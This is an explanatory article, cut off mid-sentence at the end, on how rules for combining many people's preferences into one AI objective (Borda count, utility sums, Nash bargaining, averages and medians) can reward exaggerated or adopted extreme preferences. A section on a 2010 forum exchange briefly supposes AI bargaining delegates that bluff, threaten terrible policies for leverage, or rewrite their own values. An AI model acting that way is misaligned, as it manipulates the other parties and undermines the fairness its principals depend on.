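# Do rules for combining people's values into one AI objective reward extreme or inflexible preferences?

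## How many people's values become one objective, and why someone might change theirs

An AI system that acts on behalf of many people needs one objective, but those people want different things. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns their preferences into one decision or objective. The people or groups whose preferences go into a rule are its *stakeholders*. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act according to human values, have taken most of their aggregation rules from the older fields of voting theory, welfare economics and bargaining theory.

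Under any of these rules, the outcome depends on what the stakeholders want. If a stakeholder had wanted something else, the outcome would sometimes have been different, and sometimes she would have liked it better than the one she got. She might therefore say she wants something else or, with more effort, come to want it. The worry about AI is that a rule could in this way give people a reason to become more extreme, more intense or less flexible. Whether it does depends on what inputs the rule takes from each person and how it combines them.

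### The main families of rule

Suppose five people must settle how cautious a medical chatbot should be, on a scale from 0, where it answers every question, to 10, where it sends every question to a doctor. Their favourite settings are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. A person's favourite outcome on a line like this one, or in a space with several dimensions, is their *ideal point*. Suppose also that each person likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal point.

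Ranked voting uses only the order in which each voter ranks the options. Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins. Under the Borda count with *m* options, a voter's first choice gets *m* − 1 points, the second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to 0, and the highest total wins. Under the single transferable vote, the counters eliminate the option with the fewest first places, pass each of its ballots to the next choice on that ballot, and repeat until one option has a majority. Condorcet methods pick the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one. These definitions come from *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences. The choice of rule matters because the same ballots can produce different winners.

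Suppose the five people rank three settings, 1, 4 and 7. The two most permissive people rank them 1, 4, 7, the person at 3 ranks them 4, 1, 7, and the two most cautious people rank them 7, 4, 1. Under plurality, 1 and 7 tie with two first places each. The single transferable vote eliminates 4 and elects 1 by three votes to two. Setting 4 wins the Borda count with 6 points, against 5 for setting 1 and 4 for setting 7. It also beats each of the others head-to-head by three votes to two.

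Current AI training resembles ranked voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers that people prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers designed the method for one person's feedback and that developers almost always apply it to feedback from many. The paper cites a proof that the practice is then equivalent to the Borda count, a ranked voting rule, so a company may be using a voting rule without intending to.

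Where the options lie on a line, a rule can work from the ideal points directly. The average is their total divided by the number of people:

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

For the chatbot, the mean is 20/5 = 4. The median is the middle one when the ideal points are listed in order, which here is 3. Two people want a lower setting and two want a higher one.

Adding up utilities requires more information. A *utility* is a number that represents how much a person prefers an outcome. The rule picks the outcome x with the greatest total, usually with a weight for each person:

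U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ(x) is person i's utility for outcome x, and wᵢ is that person's weight. Some writers refer to the average of people's utilities instead of the sum. For a fixed group, both pick the same outcome, since dividing every total by n doesn't change which is highest. Averaging utilities differs from averaging ideal points, though the two coincide in special cases. If each of the five people loses one unit of utility for every step away from their own ideal point, total utility is greatest at 3, the median. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, so that the fourth step takes away much more utility than the first, total utility is greatest at 4, the average.

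Alignment researchers who favour the sum usually appeal to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out its assumptions. The AI's preferences and every person's preferences must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. These are consistency conditions on choices between gambles, and anyone who meets them chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The people must also agree about how likely things are, and the AI must prefer one outcome to another whenever everyone does. It follows that the AI's utility function is a weighted sum of the people's utility functions, with the same weights for every outcome.

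The theorem does not determine how large each person's weight should be. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because someone choosing for a society without knowing which member she would become should consider herself equally likely to become any of them.

### Why utilities have no common unit

Giving people's utilities equal weights means little unless those utilities share a unit, and the usual way of measuring utility, which uses gambles, does not supply one. It assigns 0 to a person's worst outcome and 1 to her best. She then chooses between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. Her utility for the middling outcome is the value of *p* at which she is indifferent between the two. If she is indifferent at *p* = 0.7, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7 on her scale.

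This shows how large one of her gaps is relative to another of her own, but not whether the whole distance from her worst outcome to her best is larger or smaller than her neighbour's. The 0 and the 1 were also arbitrary. A scale from 0 to 100, or from 20 to 25, would have described her choices equally well.

With a sum, though, the choice of scale can determine which option wins. In the version of the five-person example where each person loses one unit per step, the total is greatest at 3. If we multiply the utilities of the person at 8 by five, the total is instead greatest at 8, his own ideal point, even though all five people would still make the same choices as before in any gamble.

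One remedy is *normalisation*, which rescales each person's utilities to a common standard, such as worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, before adding them. This makes the sum computable, but it also counts the gap between worst and best outcomes equally for everyone, even someone to whom none of the options matters much. That choice needs its own justification. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim that comparisons between people are impossible. They say most of us would give more weight to the illness if one person's refusal to wear a mask spared him some inconvenience but made someone else severely ill. They object that such judgements rest on moral reasons that utility theory does not contain. They add that comparisons can fail even for one person, who may find two options incomparable or value them differently at different times.

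Bargaining theory gets by without a common unit. In the model that John Nash published in 1950, a bargaining problem consists of the utilities that the parties could reach by agreement, together with the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point:

(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂) × … × (Uₙ − dₙ)

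where dᵢ is party i's utility if there is no deal, and no party accepts less than that. Suppose two parties each get 5 without a deal. One possible agreement gives them 8 and 7, and another gives them 9 and 6. The sums are equal. The products are 3 × 2 = 6 and 4 × 1 = 4, so the more even agreement wins. If the second party's utilities had come on a scale ten times as large, the products would have been 60 and 40, and the same agreement would have won. The zero of each scale drops out as well, since every gain is a difference. But the outcome now depends on something that has no place in the sum, namely how each party would fare if the talks broke down.

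### Extreme, intense and inflexible preferences

In ordinary speech, "extreme" can refer to unusual demands, strong feelings and unwillingness to compromise all at once. Aggregation rules respond to these traits separately, so it helps to distinguish them.

An *extreme* preference is one whose ideal point lies far from other people's, whatever its strength. For example, a retired pharmacist might believe that the medical chatbot should send every question to a doctor, when everyone else wants a setting between 1 and 4. His preference is extreme but weak, since he never uses the chatbot and would happily accept a 3 in exchange for larger type on the company's website.

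An *intense* preference is one with large utility differences between outcomes, compared with other people's preferences or with the same person's other concerns. For example, the mother of a child with epilepsy may want a 3, which is in the middle of the group. She asks the chatbot about doses at night, so a move from 3 to 5 would hurt her more than any other change under discussion. She would still accept the 5 in exchange for a nurse she could phone at any hour, because the nurse would help her more than the move would hurt her.

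An *inflexible* preference is one whose holder gives up little or nothing in exchange for concessions, or refuses to revise it. For example, a man might also want a 3 and barely notice a 5, yet refuse every trade and ignore new evidence because he made up his mind last year and does not reopen settled questions.

The last case is the hardest to express in utilities. An economist who watched the man turn down one offer after another might conclude that the setting mattered enormously to him, because a refusal to trade can look the same as a very strong preference when choices are the only evidence. But the mother bargains hard because she would lose a lot, and a good enough offer would make up for that loss, whereas the man has a policy of declining offers.

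Rules differ in which traits of people's preferences they can take into account. A ranked ballot can't show that one voter cares a hundred times as much as another. The average and the median use only each person's ideal point, so the mother's preference and the man's count equally. A sum of utilities includes the size of her loss, provided someone has chosen a common unit for measuring utility. Bargaining depends on what people will accept in exchange for what, so refusing to trade can affect the result.

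### The exchange of January 2010

The idea that people might change their values to suit an AI's rule for combining them came up in January 2010 in an open thread on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The computer engineer Wei Dai wanted a way to program an AI to represent a group's interests. The standard utilitarian answer was to average the members' utility functions, but there is no common unit for comparing utility between people. He suggested letting AIs bargain instead.

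Wei Dai's scheme starts with one AI for each person, programmed with that person's utility function. At a set time in the future, one of these AIs, chosen at random, will get control of the universe. Until then they negotiate, with help in enforcing their agreements if they need it. Wei Dai thought that designers would have to teach AIs to negotiate anyway, so this part of the scheme would take no extra work. He also thought the scheme was obviously fair, since everyone started with equal bargaining power.

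The draw determines the disagreement point. If the talks fail, n worlds are equally likely, each shaped to a different person's values. Person i's utility without a deal is therefore the average of Uᵢ over those n worlds. The AIs would look for a plan they all preferred to this lottery. Wei Dai explained that if they all agreed on one, it would not matter which AI won the draw.

One participant doubted that equal chances in the draw meant equal bargaining power, because an AI's power might depend on its values. Wei Dai conceded that it might, and linked this to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that a delegate could threaten some terrible policy to gain leverage over the others. Even without threats, if the values an AI represents affect how much it can get for its owner, some values give their owners an advantage in bargaining.

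Another commenter showed how a person could use this. Suppose his ideal amount of some good X is 6 units. He could program his AI to want 12 but accept 6 if the other AIs made concessions on another good, Y. The trick would work on AIs that did not want much X themselves.

An owner can gain by having an AI that wants more than he does. Suppose he wants 6 units of X, the other side wants none, and the two sides tend to meet halfway. An AI that wants 6 units gets 3, while an AI that wants 12 gets the 6 he hoped for. The second AI can also ask for something in return for the 6 units it gave up, even though the owner had no use for units 7 to 12 and so lost nothing.

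The commenter made one exception, saying the scheme would be safe from exaggeration if its designers could extract a sincere and accurate utility function directly from each person's brain.

Someone replying in the thread disputed both halves of this. If the AIs could not read each other's minds, the commenter argued, nobody would need to deceive his own AI, because he could tell it his true preferences and leave the bluffing to the AI, which would be better at it. If the AIs could read each other's minds, he would do better to let his AI rewrite itself. The commenter then argued that reading values from people's brains would also leave the scheme open to exploitation, because people could strategically rewrite their own preferences, much as an AI could. Someone who did this would get what he wanted when he made the decision, though he might not be happy with the result after the rewriting.

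Nobody in the exchange tested or proved any of this, and people can't edit their desires the way a programmer edits a number. But the reply identified a limit on what better measurement can achieve. Better measurement could detect exaggeration by finding a difference between what a person wants and what the rule receives, but there is no such difference to find when the person has changed what they want.

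### Misreporting and adoption

*Misreporting* is reporting a preference to the rule that one doesn't hold. *Adoption* is changing one's preference, so that an accurate reading would find the new one. The two compare as follows in the case of the 6 units.

| | What the person wants | What the rule receives |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 6 | 6 |
| Misreporting | 6 | 12 |
| Adoption | 12, formerly 6 | 12 |

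Misreporting has been studied longer, and the best-known result about it is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on voting rules. A rule that uses only the number it receives must return the same outcome in the last two rows, since it receives a 12 in both. A person could therefore gain as much influence by really wanting 12 as by pretending to want it.

A designer might detect a misreport with a lie detector, a brain scan or a close study of someone's past choices. None of these would reveal a false report from someone who had fully adopted the new values, because that person would be reporting them truthfully. One plan that would not rely on people's reports is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer.

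They also differ for the person. Suppose the bargaining again ends at 6 units. The misreporter has exactly what he wants, but the adopter now wants 12 and is 6 short. By his present standard he has done badly, even though his earlier self would have been delighted. Adoption therefore gains the same influence but leaves the person less satisfied, so anyone who chooses it on purpose must put what he wants today ahead of what he will want after the change.

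But people can adopt a preference without intending to. A man who argues for 12 units every week, at first as a tactic, may come to believe in it after some years. He has still adopted the preference, because the definition depends on the preference he ends up with, whatever his reasons for acquiring it.

Both definitions assume that people have definite preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often construct their preferences from reasons and values when a choice comes up, and that their answers depend on the question. They imagine a company that asks users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. If the company had instead asked the same users what they thought was best overall, considering the law and writers' interests, many might have said no. Those users would have given different answers without misreporting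 their preferences or adopting new ones. A designer who wants to detect misreported or adopted preferences must first decide which question to ask people.

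## What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows, and what it does not

A rule is *strategyproof* if no one can ever get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their preferences, and *manipulable* if someone sometimes can. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved, in 1973 and 1975 papers, that nearly all voting rules are manipulable. The theorem shows only that someone can sometimes gain by misreporting. It does not show that these rules encourage people to take more extreme positions, because the misreport that helps can be more moderate than the person's true preferences.

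### The theorem and its conditions

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, stated the theorem compactly. It concerns rules that take a ranking of the options from each voter and pick a single option without any use of chance. Every such rule has at least one of these properties:

- It is manipulable.
- It is dictatorial, meaning that one particular voter always gets her favourite among the possible outcomes.
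- It has at most two possible outcomes.

Few groups would accept a dictator or limit the choice to two options before the vote, so in practice most have to use a manipulable rule.

The theorem depends on several conditions. There must be at least three possible outcomes. With only two, a simple majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help that option. Voters must also be free to submit any ranking, as *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, makes explicit. If the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their ideal point, many rankings can't occur, and picking the median ideal point is strategyproof. Finally, the rule must not use chance. A rule that does can be strategyproof without having a fixed dictator, but it has drawbacks.

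### Why it holds

The proof is short for two voters and three options. Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing between A, B and C, any of the three can win, and the rule is strategyproof. With Ann's ballot fixed, Ben's menu is the set of outcomes he can bring about by changing his own. When Ben votes honestly, he must get his favourite outcome on the menu, because otherwise he would gain by submitting a ballot that produces it.

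1. If both voters rank the same option first, it wins. Some pair of ballots makes A win, for example. Replace Ann's ballot in that pair with any ballot that ranks A first. A must still win, or someone who honestly held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one. The same goes for Ben's ballot. It follows that Ann's first choice is always on Ben's menu, because he can rank it first too.
2. Ben's menu depends only on Ann's first choice. Suppose two of her possible ballots both rank A first, but C is on Ben's menu under only one of them. If Ben ranks C first and A second, that ballot makes C win and the other makes A win. If Ann honestly held the ranking that makes C win, she would gain by submitting the other.
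3. The menu contains either one option or all three. Suppose that when Ann ranks A first, the menu is A and B. Let her ranking be A, C, B and let Ben's be C, B, A. Then B wins, which is her last choice. If she had ranked C first, as Ben does, she would have got C.
4. The menu can't have one option for some of Ann's first choices and three for others. Suppose it is only A when she ranks A first, but has all three options when she ranks B first. If her ranking is B, A, C and Ben's favourite is C, then C wins. She would have done better to rank A first.

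So either Ben's menu always contains only Ann's favourite, which makes Ann the dictator, or it always contains every option, which makes Ben the dictator.

For larger groups, *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives a proof based on which sets of voters can block an option. A set blocks B in favour of A if B can never win when everyone in the set ranks A above B. Under a strategyproof rule where every option can win, one camp can always block when the voters are divided into two. If two blocking sets overlap, their shared members can also block. Repeatedly dividing the voters narrows this power to one person.

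Ann misreports in two ways in the two-voter proof. In steps 3 and 4 she backs her second choice instead of her favourite to avoid her last choice. In step 2 she keeps her favourite at the top and reorders the options below it. The theorem guarantees that under any rule with no dictator and at least three possible outcomes, some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting, but it does not guarantee either kind of misreport in particular.

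### Ballots that are not rankings

Gibbard's 1973 paper showed that asking people for something other than a ranking mostly does not avoid the problem. His theorem covers any procedure without chance in which each person chooses from a list of possible actions, such as ticking boxes, giving scores or naming a price. If at least three outcomes are possible and no single person can force whichever one she likes, then at least one person could have preferences for which no action is best regardless of what the others do.

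In approval voting, for example, each voter approves as many options as she likes, and the option with the most approvals wins. Suppose a voter prefers A to B and B to C. If the contest is between B and C, she should approve both A and B. If it is between A and B, she should approve only A. Neither ballot puts a worse option above a better one, so it would be odd to call either a lie. But she can't choose between them without guessing how other people will vote.

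The same applies to a rule that adds up people's reported utilities. People can misreport numbers in more ways than they can misreport rankings.

### Drawing one ballot by lot

A simple rule called *random dictatorship* removes the incentive to misreport without appointing a permanent dictator. It draws one ballot at random from all those cast and adopts the option ranked first on it.

Zeckhauser (1973), in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, explained why honesty is the best policy under it. With m voters, each ballot has a 1/m chance of deciding the result. A voter who writes B when she prefers A moves a probability of 1/m from A to B, so her expected utility changes by

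(1/m) × (v_B − v_A)

where v_A and v_B are her utilities for the two options. Since she likes B less, the change is a loss. It matters that the chances of a third option C stay the same. If a vote for B also made C less likely, a voter who slightly preferred A to B and dreaded C would switch to B.

The draw gives extreme voters no advantage. In the chatbot example, with ideal points at 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, suppose the person at 8 asked for 10 instead. The average of the five possible results would rise from 4 to 4.4, but he would be worse off, because the result would change only when his ballot was drawn, and he would then get 10 instead of 8. He also could not gain, by his present standards, from really coming to want 10.

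In his 1977 paper, Gibbard set out to find every strategyproof rule that uses chance. A voter's ranking of the options doesn't determine which gambles she prefers. Conitzer and Walsh give the example of a voter who ranks a, b, c. If her utilities are 3, 2 and 0, she prefers b to a coin flip between a and c, but if they are 3, 1 and 0, she prefers the coin flip. Gibbard therefore used a strict definition of strategyproofness, which requires that honesty be best for every set of utilities that fits the voter's ranking.

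Gibbard proved that every strategyproof voting rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules of two simple types. In one type, a single voter's ballot decides the outcome. In the other, only two options can win, however people vote. For example, a group could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. This method is strategyproof, but if everyone has the same favourite and it isn't drawn, the group gets an option they all like less.

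Suppose we require that an option never win when everyone prefers some other option to it. With three or more options, this eliminates the rules limited to a fixed pair, since everyone might prefer a third option to both. Gibbard showed that only lotteries over dictators remain. If every voter must also have the same influence, the only rule left is to draw the dictator with equal chances, as *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) notes. This assumes that nobody ranks two options as tied. The paper's main result is that the rule can't keep all its good properties when ties are allowed.

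The draw is fair in advance, but the result reflects one person's wishes. If 99 people want one option and 1 person wants another, the dissenter has a 1% chance of deciding for everyone. A group could expect the luck to even out over many small decisions, but not when it chooses one lasting objective.

It can also miss a compromise that everyone would prefer. Zeckhauser's example has two voters and three options:

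| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1's utility | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Voter 2's utility | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

The draw picks A or C with equal probability, so each voter expects 0.5. Both would get 0.9 from B, but B cannot win because it is nobody's first choice.

The chatbot group has the same problem. Suppose each person's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen setting and their ideal point. Then all five people, including the two at the ends, have an expected loss 6.8 units higher under the draw than if the group adopted setting 4.

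Gibbard showed that a better-designed lottery could not fix this. With three or more options, every strategyproof rule except a dictatorship sometimes passes over an alternative that would give everyone higher expected utility. He called the strategyproof rules that use chance "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions.

Later researchers have relaxed Gibbard's conditions to look for a better rule than random dictatorship, with little success. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) allows a small probability of choosing an option that everyone considers worse than another, and concludes that this doesn't lead to particularly appealing rules. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) requires honesty to be the best strategy only for voters with certain utility functions.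 When nine in ten voters share a favourite, random dictatorship chooses it 90% of the time, and ideally a rule would choose it more often. The paper shows that no strategyproof rule can do significantly better if it must never choose an option that everyone considers worse than another, and if voters may be nearly indifferent between their top two options.

### A misreport can be more moderate or more hostile

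Suppose nine people vote by plurality on three options, Left, Middle and Right, with ties going to Right.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Middle | Right |
| 4 | Middle | Left | Right |
| 4 | Right | Middle | Left |

If everyone votes honestly, Middle and Right get four votes each and Right wins the tie, which is the worst result for the one Left voter. If she votes for Middle instead, Middle wins by five votes to four. No other voter can gain by misreporting alone, since the Right voters already have their favourite and a Middle voter who switches only takes a vote away from Middle. The only misreport that helps the voter who makes it is therefore a move towards the centre. The result would be the same if the Left voter really came to prefer Middle, so under this rule she has a reason to moderate her views as well as her vote.

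Plurality can also reward a voter for moving away from the centre. Suppose the lone voter ranks Middle first, Left second and Right third, while four of the other eight rank Left, Middle, Right and four rank Right, Middle, Left. Honest voting again produces a tie that Right wins. This time the lone voter does best by voting for Left, a position further from the centre than her own. In both elections she abandons an option that can't win for one that can. Whether that makes her look more moderate or more extreme depends on which options can win.

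An incentive to moderate can still do harm. Conitzer and Walsh point out that a very popular option may lose because everyone expects it to do badly and votes for something else. The count would then not show how popular the option was, so voters would have no better information next time.

The Borda count, which awards 2, 1 and 0 points when there are three options, can reward a very different misreport. Suppose three voters rank B, A, C and two rank A, B, C. B wins by 8 points to 7. The two A supporters may like B nearly as much as A, but B is A's only close rival. If both move B to last place, A wins by 7 points to 6. If only one does, A and B tie at 7 points, and A wins if ties go to A.

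The B supporters can respond in kind. These are the totals as each side joins in:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes honestly | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| The two A supporters rank B last | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| The three B supporters also rank A last | 4 | 6 | 5 |

B wins, as it would have if everyone had been honest. But C, which all five voters consider the worst option, has gone from no points to within one point of winning.

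The A supporters exaggerated how much they dislike B, a close rival. By ranking C between A and B, they widened the gap between A and B from 1 point to 2. This is closer to faking an intense preference than an extreme one, since A is at the top of both their honest and their dishonest ballots. Such exaggeration also matters for AI training on human feedback, because that method is equivalent to the Borda count.

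The theorem does not show how often such opportunities arise or how easily people could find them. A rule counts as manipulable even if just one voter could gain in one possible election. In the examples above, the voters needed a good idea of how everyone else would vote. They might also have needed to do some calculation, and Conitzer and Walsh review research on whether that need could deter manipulation.

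Under the Borda count, a single voter who knows the other ballots can use a simple method to find a ballot that makes her preferred option win, if one exists. She ranks that option first, then fills each lower place with any remaining option that can go there without overtaking it. If no remaining option fits the next place, none of her possible ballots would work. Under the single transferable vote, the same problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case as elections grow. This gives little protection against strategic voting when there are few options, because with three options a voter has only six possible rankings to try.

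### How often real voters vote strategically

Most evidence about strategic voting comes from elections where each voter names one candidate. *The Many Faces of Strategic Voting*, a volume of case studies from eight countries, gives the classic definition, in which a voter whose favourite has no chance votes for her second choice to keep out her last. The lone Left voter did this in the plurality example.

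Estimates of how common strategic voting is differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) used data from a Japanese general election to distinguish voters who think strategically from those who vote for someone other than their favourite. They estimated that 63.4% to 84.9% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of those strategic voters did the latter. These figures imply that roughly 1% to 4% of all voters misrepresented their first choice. For the other strategic voters, strategic and honest voting led to the same ballot, as they do for anyone whose favourite is a serious contender.

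Spenkuch, in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, found a much higher figure in Germany, where people cast one vote for a local candidate and another for a party. About 35% of voters abandoned their favourite candidate when she was not in contention. The two findings are compatible because Spenkuch's figure covers only voters whose favourite can't win, while the Japanese one also includes strategic voters whose favourite could. The German figure is the better guide to how people respond when they have a reason to misreport, and it suggests that only a minority, though a large one, will do so.

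It is less clear why the others stay loyal. Spenkuch (2018), in *Expressive vs. strategic voters*, used German elections to test whether people vote according to their chance of deciding the result or for the satisfaction of supporting their favourite. Neither of these standard accounts could explain the most prominent patterns in the data, and voters did not divide neatly into types. A designer therefore can't assume that a fixed share of people will always be honest.

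These studies provide little evidence about the tactic in the Borda example, because a voter who can name only one candidate cannot exaggerate their hostility to a close rival by ranking that rival last. The Japanese and German figures measure how often voters compromise.

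## Extreme positions: averages reward them, medians do not

The misreport that helps a voter under plurality voting is often a compromise, but under a rule that averages people's ideal points on a line, it is an exaggeration. People who want an outcome above the average gain by asking for more than they want, and those who want one below it gain by asking for less. The median gives nobody this incentive, but only because it takes no account of how far apart people's ideal points are.

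### How an average pays for distance

Suppose three people are choosing a policy setting from 0 to 10. Their ideal points are 4, 6 and 9, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal point. If they all report honestly, the average is about 6.33.

Each unit that someone adds to their report raises the average by a third of a unit, however extreme the report already is. The person at 9 can raise the dial to 6.67 by reporting 10, and the person at 4 can lower it to 5 by reporting 0. In a group of n people, the report that would bring the average exactly to someone's ideal point is

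n × (their ideal point) − (the sum of everyone else's reports)

If the report that would bring the average to a person's preferred value is off the scale, the best they can do is report the nearer end. To bring the average to 4 when the other two honestly report 6 and 9, the person at 4 would need to report 12 − 15 = −3, so he reports 0, the bottom of the scale. *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) quotes the statistician Francis Galton, who objected in 1907 that averages give "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness".

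Once the other two report 0 and 10, the person at 6 can get the average she wants by reporting 8, which brings the total to 18. The other two would still like to move the average, but they are already at the ends of the scale. These reports form an *equilibrium*, meaning that no one can gain by changing only their own report.

| Ideal point | Equilibrium report | Distance from 6.33, if all are honest | Distance from 6, by original ideal | Distance from 6, if the report becomes the ideal |
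|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.33 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.67 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | | 5.33 | 5 | 12 |

The exaggeration moves the dial by only a third of a point, and the total distance between the outcome and people's original ideals even falls slightly. The person at 9 does worse than if everyone had been honest, but he would do worse still if he went back to reporting 9 while the others kept exaggerating, because the dial would drop to 5.67.

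The result is much worse if people really adopt the positions they reported. The dial still goes to 6, but the total distance is 12, more than twice what it was when everyone reported honestly. The exaggeration might also continue. The person in the middle reported 8 to get 6. If she came to want 8, a setting of 6 would no longer satisfy her, and she could raise the dial to 6.67 by reporting 10.

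Building on earlier work, Louis and colleagues give a formula for the equilibrium. With n people, the equilibrium is the median of their ideal points and n − 1 fixed points that divide the scale into n equal parts. For example, if three people have ideal points of 4, 6 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, the fixed points are 3.33 and 6.67. The combined list is 3.33, 4, 6, 6.67, 9, so the equilibrium is 6.

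The formula's result also depends on the designer's choice of scale. If the same three people had a dial that ran from 0 to 20, the fixed points would be 6.67 and 13.33, and the outcome would be 6.67. The people at 4 and 6 would both report 0, while the person at 9 would report 20. The wider scale would let them exaggerate more, and their total distance from the outcome would be greater than under honest averaging. On a scale with no ends there would be no equilibrium, because the people at 4 and 9 could keep exaggerating further to counter each other.

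On a fixed scale, though, exaggeration can move the average only a limited distance. According to *Assessing the extent of strategic manipulation*, if a large population's average ideal point is the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, the equilibrium outcome is within roughly 0.2 of it. On the dial, that would be roughly between 3 and 7.

### Why the median does not

The median of 4, 6 and 9 is 6, and it stays 6 if the person at 9 reports 10 instead. He can change it only by reporting a number below 6, which would lower the dial when he wants to raise it. Similarly, the person at 4 wants a lower setting but can change the median only by raising it. The person at 6 already has her favourite setting.

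The argument works for any odd number of people. Someone whose ideal point is above the median can change the median only by reporting a point below it, which moves the outcome further from their ideal. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that reporting one's true ideal point is therefore the best strategy under the median rule, whatever the others do. His result requires only that each person like outcomes less the further they lie from the ideal point in either direction, so a step up may bother someone much more than a step down.

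The median also gives people no reason to adopt a more extreme position. If the person at 9 really came to want 10, the dial would stay at 6, and he would be less satisfied with it. This resistance to extremes is one reason researchers have proposed a median-based method for training AI on human feedback.

In this example, the median of honest reports equals the average of the reports after everyone has exaggerated. A designer could make the two match in every case by adding the fixed points from the formula to the list before taking the median. These points act like extra votes that never change, so honest reporting is still each person's best strategy.

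Without them, the median can give a very different outcome from the average. Suppose 51 people want 2 and 49 want 9. The median is 2, and it would still be 2 if the 49 wanted 3. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 5.43. In equilibrium, the larger group reports 0 and the smaller group reports 10, so the average is 4.9. The total distance between the outcome and what people want is nearly the same under both rules, at 343 for the median and 349 for the average with strategic reports. But the median leaves 49 people 7 units from what they want, while the strategic average leaves nobody more than 4.1 units away. So a minority might reasonably prefer the average, despite the exaggeration.

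Like the average, the median ignores how strongly people care, so it would choose 2 even if that setting would ruin the 49 and the 51 barely cared.

### When there is more than one dial

An AI's objective has many dimensions, and the median is harder to apply to several at once. The simplest method is to take the median in each dimension separately. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, cite a proof that no individual can gain by misreporting their preferences under this method, though a group acting together sometimes can. An alternative is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's ideal points, but under this method even one person can sometimes gain by misreporting.

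Taking the median of each quantity separately also fails when the quantities are linked, as they are in a budget. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, give the example of three people who each want to split the money equally between two of three projects, with a different pair for each person. The median for every project is half the budget, so the group would spend one and a half times what it has.

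One remedy is to scale the medians up or down until they fit the budget, but this brings back the incentive to misreport. In another of Puppe and Rollmann's examples, five people divide 100 units among three projects:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's ideal | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Person 2's ideal | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| Person 3's ideal | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| Person 4's ideal | 70 | 10 | 20 |
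| Person 5's ideal | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Median after scaling | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 |

Person 1 thinks that project 3 gets too much. If she reports 35, 35 and 30, the medians become 10, 10 and 30. Scaling doubles them to 20, 20 and 60, exactly the split she wanted. She got it by exaggerating her disagreement with the outcome, as people do under an average.

### Averaging moral preferences for driverless cars

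Feffer and colleagues analysed a proposal to average people's values for use in an AI system. The proposal used answers from the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people judged dilemmas about driverless cars, such as whether a car should hit a barrier and kill its passengers or hit pedestrians. After the study, other researchers proposed inferring from each participant's answers how much weight that person gave to each feature of the outcomes. They would average these weights across participants, and a car would use the averages to score its options.

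We can picture each list of weights as an arrow, or vector. Feffer and colleagues assume that members of the majority all share one arrow, members of the minority all share another, and options vary evenly in every direction. The two groups then disagree about a share of choices equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180°. At 90°, they disagree about half. When they disagree, the averaged arrow matches one group's choice or the other's.

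Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its share of these disputes. These are the results of applying the model to a minority of 30%:

| Angle between the groups | Share of choices they dispute | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

Moving further from the majority helps the minority only up to a point, after which the minority does worse. When its arrow points largely against the majority's, it mostly shortens the averaged arrow rather than turning it, and only the averaged arrow's direction matters. On the dial, moving further away helps all the way to the end of the scale.

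Suppose the groups can now choose what to report. Every arrow in the model has length 1, so a group can misreport the direction of its preferences but not their strength. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can find a report that makes the averaged arrow match its own true preferences. If the minority is 30% of the population and its arrow is at 90° to the majority's, the majority can cancel the minority's influence by reporting an arrow turned about 25° away from it. The minority then wins none of the disputes, compared with 26% if both groups had reported honestly, and it cannot do better by misreporting its own preferences.

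Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens in every equilibrium where the groups don't choose their reports at random. The majority wins every contested case. If α is the minority's share of the population, such an equilibrium exists only when the angle between the groups' true preferences is less than
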